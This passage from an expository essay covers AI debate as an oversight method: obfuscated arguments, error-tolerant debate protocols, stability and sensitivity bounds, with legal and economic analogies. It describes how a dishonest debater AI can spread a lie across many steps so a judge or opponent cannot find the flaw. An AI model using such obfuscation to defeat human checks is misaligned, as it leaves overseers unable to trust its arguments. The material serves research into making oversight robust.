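3. The judge can recognise the flaw once Bob has shown it to her.

If all three are true, Bob can defeat every false conclusion, and Alice does best to defend only true ones.

With RSA-2048, a flawed step must exist, because the number would be prime if none of the 100 ranges contained a factor. The judge could recognise the flaw by dividing RSA-2048 by the factor Bob named and finding no remainder. But Bob can't name a factor, so the argument's second premise is false.

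Irving and colleagues' 2018 theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano never expected real debaters to have that. They had hoped that the shortcuts an AI system uses to solve a problem would also guide it through a tree too large to search, but they came to think this was too optimistic.

A quick way to reach the right answer may not help you find the flaw in someone else's argument. A physicist knows that floating ice displaces its own weight in water, so when the ice melts, it fills the space it took up below the surface and the water level stays the same. If Alice uses dozens of claims about pressure, buoyancy and escaping air to argue that the level changes, the physicist can be sure that one of them is wrong but may still have to check them all.

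### How to write an argument like this

Barnes and Christiano give a general recipe. Alice starts with the answer she has to defend and looks for a related sub-claim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50 percent likely to be true if her answer is wrong. The sub-claim should sound like something an honest debater would say. It should also be substantial enough that, if it is false and the judge accepts it, it supports her answer. She then defends the sub-claim in the same way. After many rounds, she is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to prove almost anything.

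They also show how this works in formal logic. P ⇒ Q means "if P, then Q", and is false only when P is true and Q is false. Alice wants to prove F, which is false. She picks a statement A that is equally likely to be true or false as far as anyone can tell, and claims both A and A ⇒ F. One of these claims must be false, because if A is true, then A ⇒ F is false.

She then picks two more uncertain statements, B and C, and uses one to split each claim again. She defends A by claiming B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A, and defends A ⇒ F in the same way with C. Exactly one of the four resulting claims is false:

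| A | Other statement that matters | The only false claim |
|---|---|---|
| False | B is true | B ⇒ A |
| False | B is false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |
| True | C is true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| True | C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |

If A, B and C are independent, each claim has a 1/4 chance of being the false one. Each further round doubles the number of claims but still leaves only one false, so after 20 rounds Alice has about a million claims. Each split is valid, so the judge has no reason to object to the argument's structure.

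### One hundred steps

For an argument with 100 steps that must all be true, two calculations are easy to confuse, partly because both involve 1 percent.

Suppose exactly one of an argument's 100 steps is flawed and Bob has no idea which. If he picks a step at random, he finds the flaw with probability 1/100. To have a better than even chance, he has to check 51 different steps. Favouring some steps over others doesn't guarantee him better odds, because at least one step will always have a 1/100 or lower chance of being picked, and the error may be there. Li and colleagues use the same calculation for an argument with n steps, where one check may have only a 1/n chance of finding a single error.

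The other calculation concerns whether there is an error at all. Suppose each step is right with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The probability that the whole argument is right is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37,

so it contains at least one error with probability 0.63. Nobody has searched for anything yet. For the whole argument to be right with probability 0.9, each step would have to be right with probability of about 0.999.

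In both cases, each step is 99 percent likely to be right. But with exactly one error the argument is certainly wrong, and with independent errors it has a 37 percent chance of being right. If all the possible errors had the same cause, such as a misprint in a table that every step relies on, the chance would be 99 percent. To work out how far to trust the argument, the judge therefore needs to know how the errors are related as well as how confident she is in each step.

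### Why Bob cannot just say that there is a flaw

Bob could tell the judge the truth, which is that the conclusion is false and there must be a flaw somewhere, although he can't find it. But a dishonest Bob could say exactly the same about a sound argument. If the judge believes him, he can defeat any long argument, and if she doesn't, Alice can win with any obfuscated one:

| The judge's rule when Bob cannot name a flawed step | Sound argument | Obfuscated argument |
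|---|---|---|
| Accept the argument | Right | Wrong |
| Reject the argument | Wrong | Right |

In the terms used for debate protocols, accepting gives up soundness and rejecting gives up completeness.

Reading a few steps hardly helps. Every step she checks in a sound argument will be correct, and almost every step in an obfuscated one will be correct too. Suppose the judge starts out thinking that a 100-step argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain exactly one flaw, and she checks steps at random without finding anything wrong:

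| Different steps checked, all correct | Probability that the argument contains a flaw |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 49.7% |
| 50 | 33% |
| 90 | 9% |
| 99 | 1% |

She has to read most of the argument before she can be reasonably sure, and the debate was supposed to save her from doing that.

The judge might still hope to recognise an obfuscated argument by its style, and with RSA-2048 she probably could. Barnes and Christiano doubt that their example would cause trouble in a real debate. Bob can show her a test for primes with a proof that the test works. Alice may reply that the proof has a flaw she can't find, but Bob can explain that an error in a short proof is much easier to find than a factor of a huge number. Alice's failure to find an error is therefore evidence that there is none, even though Bob's failure to find a factor means very little.

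They found no such difference in the physics debates. Obfuscated arguments are long and depend on every step, but honest arguments can be like that too. One honest argument already had around 30 claims when its author had written out less than half of the tree. The judge also can't demand that debaters give their real reasons, because an expert often relies on intuitions that a layperson can't check, and has to replace them with a longer argument. Barnes told Filan that she might notice something suspicious in a debate about mechanics, where arguments from energy tend to be simpler than arguments from forces, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. Even an expert who notices something may be unable to justify the suspicion to the judge if it comes from having seen many similar problems.

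### A refutation out of reach

In the economic models of the lawsuit and the former partners, whenever a refutation exists, somebody can present it, and the only uncertainty is whether that person wants to.

Bob's evidence can be defined in two ways. If it includes every refutation that exists, it includes the factor of RSA-2048, so Lipman's refutability condition holds and the judge should learn the truth. If it includes only what Bob can work out before the debate ends, he usually has no evidence against an obfuscated argument, just as he would have none against a sound one, so no procedure can tell the two cases apart. "Believe unless refuted" only works if refutability holds under the second definition, because somebody has to produce the refutation.

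Unlike an opponent who stays silent because his client is safe, Bob wants to refute Alice, and he knows that she is wrong. But when he names no flaw, the judge can't tell whether none exists or he couldn't find it. Silence is similarly ambiguous in Dye's model, where a seller who proves nothing may have bad news or no evidence.

Fines help less when refutations are this hard to find. When the defendant's lawyer could disprove a false figure nine times out of ten, a fine of $111 was enough to deter a false claim of $1,000. If the lawyer could do so only once in 100 times, a plaintiff with damages of $1 could expect $990.01 from that claim. The fine would have to be at least $98,901 to deter it, and a plaintiff who had made one honest mistake would risk the same fine.

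### Attempted remedies

Barnes and Christiano had fixed several earlier problems by changing the rules of the debate, but none of those changes solved this one. Cross-examination catches a debater who changes her answers to suit the branch under discussion, but Alice can give the same answer about every range each time. Another rule made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose which claim to pursue. A debater who knows where the lie is recovers those points by winning, but will usually lose them if she has to guess among 100 steps.

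Barnes and Christiano also let debaters state probabilities and scored them for accuracy. Bob could then say that each range has a 99 percent chance of containing no factor, while Alice says almost 100 percent. Bob would score better on average, but only over many debates and with a judge who makes mistakes far less often than one time in 100. With a million steps, the two debaters' probabilities would differ by only one in a million. In the honest physics arguments, the judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident about a single claim to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

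A more drastic solution is to have both debaters write out their whole arguments and have every step checked by an AI model trained to imitate a human judge. This works if the arguments are short enough. But it limits debate to the complexity class MA, which contains the questions for which a "yes" has a polynomial-length proof that a judge can check in polynomial time using random choices. Barnes and Christiano had hoped to reach NEXP. Under this restriction, Brown-Cohen and colleagues write, an AI system that writes software would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

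*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a way for Bob to show that Alice is bluffing. He multiplies two primes of his own and asks a copy of Alice, who hasn't seen the debate, whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If she says there is none, he can reveal the factor. If she says she doesn't know, he has some evidence that she couldn't have known the answers in the real debate either.

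This works only if Bob can make up a question together with its answer and Alice cannot distinguish it from the real questions. Neither condition always holds. For some puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions, which scramble their input in a way that is hard to reverse, making up a puzzle with a known answer is too hard. And if Alice says "I don't know" to Bob's question, he still has to show that it was as difficult as the real one, and nobody had found a useful way to formalise this comparison.

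Barnes and Christiano turned to an approach called *learning the prior*, which aims to make what a system has learnt from data trustworthy without a debate about each case. Barnes explained to Filan why debate struggles with such knowledge. A system may use a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. To defend the rule in a debate, the system would have to report how well the rule worked on each half of the training data, then on each half of those halves, and so on. An efficient system would have discarded those records. But learning the prior was still a research proposal, and it would supplement debate without making flaws in long arguments easier to find.

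Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge in a debate can trust an argument only if a random search would be likely to find a flaw if the conclusion were false. This is true of short arguments, and of arguments whose conclusion holds unless many of their steps are wrong. Protocols published in 2025 and 2026 rely on arguments of the second kind.

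## Decompositions that tolerate errors in single steps

Since 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen and several co-authors have designed three debate protocols for arguments whose conclusions can hold despite small errors in single steps. Each protocol has a number that measures how far such errors can move the conclusion, and its guarantees weaken as that number grows.

### Random answers and the Lipschitz condition

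In the circuit debate, every step was either right or wrong, but people can disagree about the same evidence. Of 100 people who read a study, 75 may see a serious flaw in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) therefore treat each human answer as an independent random draw, with a fixed probability of "yes" for each question. Alice and Bob argue about a program that asks people many such questions. Alice claims that the program returns "yes" with a probability of at least 2/3. If she is wrong, the probability is at most 1/3.

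Randomness gives Alice a new way to lie, by spreading the lie thinly over many steps. Suppose the program asks 99 questions and returns "yes" only if all 99 answers are "yes". The program always returns "yes" if people would answer "yes" to each question every time, but the probability that it does so falls to about 0.37 if they would answer "yes" only 99 percent of the time, as it did for the argument with 100 steps. The judge would need many answers to any single question to tell 99 percent from 100.

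The *Lipschitz condition* limits how much such errors can add up. Write O for the true probabilities of the human answers and O′ for any other set of probabilities. A program is K-Lipschitz if, on every input,

|P(program returns "yes" under O) − P(program returns "yes" under O′)| < K × D,

where D is the largest difference between O and O′ on any single question. The program that needs all 99 answers has K = 99. Now take a program that goes with the majority of its 99 answers, and suppose that people would certainly say "yes" to 66 of the questions and "no" to the other 33. On this input, a K of just under 3 is enough.

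The debate goes through the program one step at a time:

1. Alice states the probability that the step gives a 1. If the step is a question to a human, this is her estimate of how often people would say "yes".
2. Alice and Bob each ask a copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop the whole part of the sum.
3. If the result is no higher than Alice's probability, they record a 1 for the step, and otherwise a 0.
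4. Bob can stop the debate if he thinks Alice's probability is wrong. If he doesn't, they go on to the next step.

If Bob stops the debate, the judge collects many human answers to that one question. Alice loses if the share of "yes" answers is too far from her probability, and wins otherwise. If Bob never stops the debate, the last recorded value determines the outcome.

The two random numbers keep the draw fair. If the copies supply 0.7 and 0.6, the sum is 1.3 and the result is its fractional part, 0.3. As long as one number is random, every result is equally likely, so the other debater can't influence the result. In the caffeine review, Alice might say that a human would find a flaw in a certain study with probability 3/4. If Bob objects, Alice wins when roughly three quarters of the raters see the flaw.

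If Bob lets every step pass, each of Alice's probabilities is within about 1/(150K) of the truth, because an honest Bob would have objected to a larger error. The debaters have in effect run the program with people whose answers have slightly different probabilities. The Lipschitz condition ensures that this changes the probability of a "yes" by less than K × 1/(150K) = 1/150. After allowing for sampling error, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the judge accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5.

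The number of human answers the judge needs grows with K² but not with the length of the program. With the constants in the proof and K = 1, she needs 192 × 150² × ln 100 answers, or about 20 million, so the theorem shows how the number grows but does not make it practical. Debate stops saving human answers once K reaches roughly the square root of the number of steps, so it does not help with the program that needs every answer to be "yes".

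An obfuscated argument does not help Alice here, because Bob can check every step. But the debaters must write out the whole argument, and both must be able to predict human answers accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say this may overestimate what AI systems can do.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) returned to decomposition trees that nobody writes out in full. In their *prover-estimator debate*, Bob estimates how likely each sub-claim is to be true instead of looking for the flaw, and Alice has to show where his estimates are wrong.

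For a tree with d levels, the debaters agree beforehand on a number ρ, which limits how sensitive Alice's splits may be. The debate then runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the question "yes" or "no", and Bob states the probability that the answer is "yes". A random draw with Bob's probability produces an answer, and Alice earns 1/ρ^(d+1) points if it matches hers.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
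3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of answers to the sub-claims.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities produces one combination, and the aggregator turns it into an answer to the claim, 1 or 0. Alice earns the difference between this answer and Bob's earlier probability if she named the right direction, and pays it if she named the wrong one.
5. Alice picks a sub-claim, and the debate continues from step 2 with Bob's probability for that sub-claim.
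6. At a leaf, the judge's answer replaces the random draw.

Bob loses as many points as Alice gains. The stakes are lowest at the top of the tree and grow by a factor of ρ with each level down, reaching one point at the leaf.

Suppose exactly one of Alice's 100 steps is wrong and neither debater knows which. Bob says just that. He gives the conclusion no chance of being true and each step a 99 percent chance. These estimates fit together, so Alice earns nothing in step 4. If she sends a random step to the judge and says that Bob's 99 percent is too low, she gains 0.01 points 99 times out of 100 and loses 0.99 points once. Her average gain is

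0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

In this version of debate, Alice earns nothing unless she can find a flaw in Bob's estimates, whereas in older versions she won if nobody could find the flaw in her argument.

But a dishonest Bob could use the same tactic against a true claim by casting a little doubt on every sub-claim. To stop him, the protocol needs *stability*. Let z be the list of correct answers to the sub-claims, and let z′ be a random list in which each answer differs from the correct one with probability at most ε. The errors may be correlated in any way. A split is ρ-stable if, for every ε and every such z′,

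P(aggregate of z′ ≠ aggregate of z) ≤ ρ × ε.

This condition is stricter than the Lipschitz condition because it allows correlated errors. In the example with 66 "yes" answers out of 99, suppose that exactly 17 of the 66, chosen at random, are wrong. Each is then wrong with probability 17/66, or about 0.26, but the majority always flips. So ρ must be at least 66/17, or about 3.9, whereas a K of just under 3 was enough when the errors were independent.

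A small case shows how stability protects Alice. Suppose her claim is true, the tree has one level, ρ is 4, and Bob gives the claim a probability of 80 percent instead of 100. Alice loses 0.2 × 1/16 = 0.0125 points on average in the first draw. She then says his estimate is too low. If Bob is honest about the sub-claims, his answers imply that her claim is certain, and she gains 0.2 × 1/4 = 0.05 points. If he doubts the sub-claims enough to justify his 80 percent, he must be off by at least 0.2/4 = 0.05 on one of them. Alice takes that sub-claim to the judge and gains 0.05 points. In either case, Bob loses more than he gained in the first draw.

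Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about the payoffs:

- **Completeness.** Suppose that, on all but a fraction γ of questions, Alice can answer every sub-claim correctly, and that, on all but a fraction γ, her splits are ρ-stable. Then she has a strategy that earns an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) points on at least 1 − 2γ of the questions, whatever Bob does.
- **Soundness.** For every strategy of Alice's, Bob has one that limits her average earnings to s/ρ^(d+1) + η, where s is the share of questions she answers correctly. Bob can make η as small as he likes by using more computation.

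If Alice lies about one question in ten, she therefore earns about a tenth less than if she never lied. Soundness doesn't depend on stability. If Alice can't find a stable split, she may earn fewer points than she should for a true claim, but she still can't gain points on average from a false one.

The guarantee covers the average over many questions rather than each one. If it rains on 30 percent of days in a town, a forecaster who gives rain a 30 percent chance every day doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet. But nobody who knows as little as he does can make money by betting against him. Similarly, Bob's estimates may be badly wrong on some questions, as long as Alice can't tell which ones. The payoffs still reward honesty in training, but the judge can't rely on the verdict of a single debate.

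The order in which the debaters choose their strategies matters too. In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. Alice has to commit first because the proof builds Bob's strategy from hers. The construction starts from uniform guesses and corrects them whenever Alice could tell them from the truth. These corrections require the true answers, so nobody could make them in practice. The proof shows only that a good strategy of moderate size exists, and training would have to find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that she always faces a Bob who has adapted to her.

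What counts as "moderate" also depends on the number of sub-claims. The bound on Bob's computation contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims in a split. This factor is 512 for q = 3 but more than 10^89 for q = 99. The theorem is therefore useful only for trees with few branches at each level.

The first version of the paper, from June 2025, defined stability through conditional probabilities, and its main theorem didn't hold. Three researchers who have since become co-authors found the error, and the July 2026 version uses the definition given here. They also showed that stability is the same as a quantity computer scientists had already named.

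### Hiding errors and looking for them

That quantity, *fractional block sensitivity*, measures how well someone can hide a set of errors that changes an aggregate answer. Li and colleagues, including the three researchers who fixed the error, based a simpler protocol on it.

Suppose Alice has marked each of q sub-claims as true or false. A set B of sub-claims is *sensitive* if reversing her marks on all of them at once would change the aggregate answer. Fractional block sensitivity is the solution of a *linear program*, which is a problem of finding the largest or smallest value of a sum under constraints that are also sums. Give each sensitive set B a weight w_B of at least 0, and

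maximize the sum of all w_B, so that for every sub-claim i, the weights of the sets that contain i add up to at most 1.

If the maximum is ρ, someone who wants to hide errors can pick each set B with probability w_B/ρ. Errors in the chosen set always change the aggregate answer, but each sub-claim is in that set with probability at most 1/ρ.

Every linear program has a *dual*, a second program with the same solution. In this case the dual describes the search for the errors. Give each sub-claim i a weight t_i of at least 0, and

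minimize t₁ + … + t_q, so that for every sensitive set B, the weights of the sub-claims in B add up to at least 1.

If Bob checks sub-claim i with probability t_i/ρ, he hits any given sensitive set with probability at least 1/ρ. The best way to hide and the best way to search therefore give the same probability of a hit, 1/ρ.

With 99 sub-claims, we can work out three cases by hand.

**Alice marks 66 sub-claims as true, and the majority decides.** As in the delivery dispute, at least 17 of the 66 must be false to overturn the majority. Bob can give each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, so every sensitive set has a weight of at least 1 and the total is 66/17. Someone hiding errors can reach the same total by spreading his weight evenly over all groups of 17, so the sensitivity is exactly 66/17, or about 3.9. Li and colleagues give 4 for a two-thirds majority, which is the limit as the number of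 sub-claims grows.

Suppose Alice marks 50 claims as true, and the majority decides. If even one of the 50 is false, she loses the majority. Each of these claims therefore needs a weight of 1, and the sensitivity is 50.

**All 99 must be true.** Any single error overturns the claim, so the sensitivity is 99.

At each level of the tree, the protocol has three steps:

1. Alice splits the current claim and marks each sub-claim as true or false. She loses if the aggregator doesn't turn these marks into the answer she has already given for the claim.
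2. Bob solves the dual program. Alice loses if the sensitivity is above the agreed limit ρ.
3. Otherwise Bob picks sub-claim i with probability t_i/(t₁ + … + t_q), and the debate continues with that sub-claim.

When they reach a leaf, the judge answers it. Alice wins if her answer agrees with the judge's.

The proof that Bob can catch a liar is short. Suppose Alice has given a wrong answer to the current claim, and let B be the set of sub-claims she has marked wrongly. If we corrected all the marks in B, the aggregator would return the right answer. It now returns the wrong one, so B is sensitive, and the weights t_i in B add up to at least 1. All the weights together add up to at most ρ. Bob therefore picks a sub-claim from B with a probability of at least 1/ρ. Alice has then given a wrong answer to the new claim too, and the same reasoning applies one level down. After d levels, Bob reaches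 a leaf that she has answered wrongly with a probability of at least

1/ρ × 1/ρ × … × 1/ρ = ρ^(−d),

unless she has already lost by breaking a rule.

Alice never loses if her claim is true, all her answers are correct, and all her splits are within the limit. The judge can therefore repeat the debate and reject the claim as soon as Alice loses once. The table shows how many debates may be needed with three levels if ρ is just high enough to allow the split.

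| Alice's case at each level | Sensitivity | Over three levels | Debates for a 95% chance of exposing a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 true, majority decides | 3.9 | About 59 | 174 |
| 50 of 99 true, majority decides | 50 | 125,000 | About 374,000 |
| All 99 required | 99 | 970,299 | About 2.9 million |

The full tree has 99³ = 970,299 leaves. If every sub-claim is necessary, repeated debate takes more human answers than reading all the leaves would. If a two-thirds majority of the sub-claims is sufficient, 174 answers are enough.

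These numbers assume that the judge answers every leaf correctly. If she gets one in 100 wrong, an honest Alice has an 83 percent chance of losing at least one of 174 debates. The judge would then have to test whether Alice loses more often than the judge's errors alone would cause, which takes more debates.

Li and colleagues improve on prover-estimator debate in two ways. Their guarantee holds for each question separately, and honesty is a *dominant strategy*, meaning that neither debater needs to know what the other will do. Bob only has to understand how the answer depends on the sub-claims, not which of them are true. This is easy for a majority vote, but for an unfamiliar aggregator the dual program may be very large, since it has one constraint for every sensitive set. When all 99 sub-claims are necessary, there are 2^99 − 1 such sets, although in that case symmetry gives the answer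 immediately.

### How sensitivity multiplies with depth

A two-thirds majority looks robust, because it survives up to 16 errors among 66 supporting sub-claims. In a deeper tree, much less of this tolerance is left. Suppose each of the 66 true sub-claims itself rests on 66 true leaves out of 99. To overturn the conclusion, someone has to overturn 17 sub-claims, and he can overturn each of them with 17 wrong leaves. If he picks the sub-claims and the leaves at random, any one of the supporting leaves is wrong with probability

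17/66 × 17/66 ≈ 0.066,

or about one in 15. The sensitivity of the whole tree is therefore 3.9², or about 15.

With three levels, 17³ = 4,913 wrong leaves out of the 66³ = 287,496 that support the conclusion are enough to overturn it. That is 1.7 percent of those leaves, compared with 26 percent with one level. With ten levels, the sensitivity would be about 780,000.

No other search strategy could do much better. Li and colleagues consider a tree with d levels in which every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and a checker who puts m questions to human judgment. They prove that some other set of leaf answers reverses the conclusion but changes the probability that he accepts it by at most m/ρ^d. Such a set can be found by placing the errors at leaves he seldom consults. To be right at least 90 percent of the time with either set, he needs at least 0.8 × ρ^d answers. With three levels,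 that is 47 answers for the two-thirds majority and 776,240 if every sub-claim is necessary.

In this result, Bob and the judge act as a single checker who can see the whole tree and question Alice, so Bob's predictions of what people would say count towards m. The bound therefore doesn't conflict with the 2023 protocol, in which the judge needs few human answers but Bob goes through the entire argument.

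The proof assumes that human judgment is a *black box*, which the checker can query but not look inside, and that the leaves are different questions. If all 99 leaves of a claim were the same question, a single answer would settle the claim, however sensitive the aggregator was.

### Which claims split this way

Claims that pool a lot of evidence are the best candidates for decompositions that tolerate errors in single steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) mention a drug that two thirds of studies find effective, and a software change supported by many overlapping tests, none of which is decisive. A claim that requires several things to all be true is also manageable if the list is short. A criminal charge with four elements has a sensitivity of 4 at the top level, although the evidence for each element adds more sensitivity at lower levels.

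By contrast, a proof that needs all of its 1,024 steps has a sensitivity of 1,024. Alice can split it into two halves, then split each half again, and so on. Each split has a sensitivity of only 2, which would pass most limits, but over ten levels these multiply to 2^10, or 1,024, so rearranging the tree doesn't make the error easier to find.

If Alice instead claims that the proof fails because step 40 is wrong, only an error about step 40 could overturn her claim. The sensitivity is therefore 1, and Bob knows exactly which step to check.

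A fully formal proof can be rewritten so that a few randomly chosen bits are enough for a meaningful check, a result in complexity theory known as the PCP theorem. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) point out that the theorem fails once some steps depend on black-box human judgment. The 2025 paper suggests that debaters could write the mathematical parts in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and leave the less precise claims to debate.

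The condition excludes some true claims. Suppose exactly 50 of the supplier's 99 deliveries were on time. Alice's claim that most were on time is true, but she loses if she has to support it in a single split with a limit of 4. However she arranges the 99 notes in a tree, the sensitivities of the levels multiply to at least 50, because changing any one of the 50 on-time notes would make her claim false. She would need different evidence, such as a signed total that both sides accept.

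Li and colleagues argue that the restriction is natural, because we should be very suspicious of an argument that relies on fuzzy human judgments and would fail if any one of them were wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that their protocol can't distinguish true arguments with unstable splits from false ones, so it is safer to reject both. They also note that Alice needs only one stable way of splitting her claim.

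This answer is good when the leaves are matters of opinion, because small errors in 99 necessary judgments add up and the judge shouldn't put much trust in the conclusion anyway. It is weaker when the leaves are plain facts, such as the date on a delivery note, because 50 punctual deliveries are a majority just as surely as 66 are.

The restriction also excludes one of the tasks that motivated this research. The 2023 paper opens with an AI system that drafts laws and contracts, where every passage has to be right, and cites misplaced commas that cost companies and governments millions. The sensitivity of the claim that a contract has no faulty clause grows in proportion to the contract's length. The 2023 protocol for human answers without randomness can handle this claim if Bob can check every clause. The later protocols, which don't require Bob to find the error, are little better than reading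 the whole contract.

### Structure in the judge's answers

If the argument can't be made less sensitive, it may help to know more about the judge. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, remove Bob. They object that debate needs two systems of equal ability, one of them truthful, and ask when a judge can check a single system on her own.

Their first answer is close to stability. A computation is *ε-robust* if its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the human answers in it are wrong. Alice records all the questions and answers and sends the judge a cryptographic fingerprint of the record, so she can't change it later. She then proves that the computation returns "yes" if the recorded answers are right. The judge checks 2/ε randomly chosen answers. If more than a fraction ε are wrong, the probability that the judge misses all of them is at most 1/e², or about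 14 percent.

With 66 "yes" answers out of 99, the majority vote gives the same result despite up to 16 errors, so ε is 16/99 and the judge checks 13 answers. If 17 of the 99 are wrong, she has about a 91 percent chance of finding at least one error. Bob would be slightly more likely to find an error with each check, because he looks only at the 66 answers that support the claim. Li and colleagues describe robustness as a special case of their condition in which every answer gets the same weight. But Chen and colleagues need a computation that is fixed in advance, whereas Alice can build a decomposition tree during the debate.

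Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This makes random mistakes rarer, but it doesn't help if every question matters. Suppose three people answer each of the 99 necessary questions. A dishonest Alice then has to misreport only two of the 297 answers, and the sensitivity rises from 99 to 148.5. Chen and colleagues leave it to future work to find out which realistic tasks are robust.

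Their other answer allows sensitive arguments but requires the judge's answers to follow a *low-degree polynomial*, a formula such as a straight line or a gentle curve. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and two different curves of degree 10 meet at most 10 times. Alice has to write her questions and answers as such curves. If one of her answers is wrong, her curve differs from the true one almost everywhere, so the judge can expose her by checking one random point, even if the argument depends on every step. This doesn't contradict the lower bound, because the judge is no longer a black box.

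A database can have this structure, since there is a standard way to extend its entries to a polynomial. It is hard to see how human judgment could have it, because the random point will usually lie between the real questions, and a person who can say whether a study is flawed has no answer for a point halfway between two studies. Chen and colleagues present the result as a first step towards judges whose answers a simple machine-learning model could learn. Li and colleagues agree that progress beyond their bound may require opening the black box, but consider it implausible that anyone could "read the code" behind human judgment.

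## Where verifiability fails to compose

Normality and stability both help a judge get from parts to a whole. Normality lets a sender combine his separate proofs into one disclosure, while stability lets a judge learn something about the whole claim by checking a few parts. Two hypothetical cases, both about a haulage firm that has to satisfy a road inspector, show that neither property implies the other.

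### One hundred drivers and 99 lorries

In the first case, the firm may operate only if all 100 of its drivers have passed a safety course. It has a record for each driver who passed, and it may hand over any number of them. The evidence is normal, because handing over every record proves as much as all the firm's possible disclosures combined. But the claim that all 100 drivers passed has a sensitivity of 100, because it is false if even one driver failed.

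In Bull and Watson's model, the inspector can easily tell whether all of a firm's drivers are qualified. She reads every record, none is false, and a firm with one unqualified driver is missing one record.

Suppose the firm can forge records, and the inspector has time to check only one, by calling the school that runs the course. If a firm with one unqualified driver hands over 100 records, one of them forged, she finds the forgery with probability 1/100. Because any firm can produce any stack of records, no stack proves anything, and the evidence is still normal only in a trivial sense.

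The inspector needs both of the economists' assumptions, that evidence is never false and that the judge reads all of it. If every record is genuine but she can read only one, she can ask for a randomly chosen driver's record, and the firm will fail to produce it one time in 100. If she also reads the whole stack, she doesn't have to telephone anyone.

In the second case, the firm has 99 lorries and may operate if most of them are roadworthy. It submits a list that marks 66 as roadworthy. The inspector has time to test only one lorry, so the firm has to bring in one picked at random from the 66. This evidence is not normal, because a firm with 66 sound lorries could prove that any one of them is sound but not that all of them are. Yet the claim is stable. As with the list of 66 deliveries, one random check exposes a false claim with probability at least 17/66.

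This result depends on the order of events and on who picks the lorry. If the firm could choose, it would bring its best lorry, and a firm with only one sound lorry would pass. The test must also be reliable.

One check still lets most false claims through, so the inspector needs a fine to deter them. If a firm gains 1 from a false claim that succeeds, the fine must be at least 99 in the first case and at least 49/17, or about 2.9, in the second.

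| | 100 drivers | 99 lorries |
|---|---|---|
| The claim requires | All 100 | A majority, with 66 listed |
| The firm can show | Every record at once | One lorry, which the inspector picks |
| Is the evidence normal? | Yes | No |
| Sensitivity | 100 | 3.9 |
| Lowest chance that one check exposes a false claim | 1 in 100 | 17 in 66 |

### Proofs that use each other up

A sender may be able to prove each of several facts but not all of them together. In the audition, there was too little time. It can also happen when proving one fact uses up the evidence needed to prove another.

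Suppose an athlete has one blood sample left, enough for one test, and two banned substances each require a separate test. If she took neither, she can prove that she didn't take the first or that she didn't take the second, but not both. If athletes can choose the test, one who took only one of the substances will pass by choosing the test for the other. If the laboratory chooses by tossing a coin, she will fail half the time.

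If there are 20 banned substances and a laboratory tests for one chosen at random, it catches an athlete who took one of them only one time in 20. Being clean requires 20 facts to be true, so the laboratory has the same problem as the inspector with the 100 drivers. If an accuser knows what the athlete took, he can name the substance before the test, just as the tenant named the missing certificate. One test is then enough, however many substances there are. But if he only knows that she took something, he can't say which test to run, just as a debater facing an obfuscated argument can't say which step is wrong.

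### Probable steps and an improbable conclusion

Unlike hard evidence, most real evidence leaves some doubt about what it proves, and these doubts add up when a conclusion depends on every step of an argument.

Civil courts face this problem. A claimant has to prove her case on the balance of probabilities, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* says can be interpreted as a probability above 0.5. Suppose an injured cyclist has to prove that Dave was the driver who hit her and that the driver was negligent. Each is 70 percent likely, and they are independent. There are four possible stories:

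| | Driver was negligent | Driver was not negligent |
|---|---|---|
| Dave was the driver | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Someone else was the driver | 0.21 | 0.09 |

Both elements meet the standard, but the claim as a whole is slightly more likely to be false than true. With five such elements, its probability would be 0.17. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen used this difficulty in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977) to argue against treating legal proof as a matter of probability. Stefaniak and Urbaniak (2018), in *Varieties of Legal Probabilism*, still list it among the problems a general probabilistic model of legal proof must solve.

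The *preface paradox*, which David Makinson formulated in 1965, has the same structure. An author believes every claim in her book, but writes in the preface that some errors surely remain. Both attitudes seem reasonable, yet the book's claims and the preface's statement cannot all be true. Clermont (2023), in *Beliefs and Probabilities*, gives the example of ten independent claims that are each 90 percent likely to be true. The chance that at least one is false is 65 percent.

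Raising the standard for each claim doesn't remove the paradox. Suppose we believe whatever is at least 99 percent likely. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, we would then believe of each ticket that it will lose, while knowing that one will win. A large enough lottery creates the same problem for any fixed threshold below certainty, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* explains. Henry Kyburg, who devised the example, concluded that we need not believe the conjunction of everything we believe. Many others gave up the fixed threshold instead.

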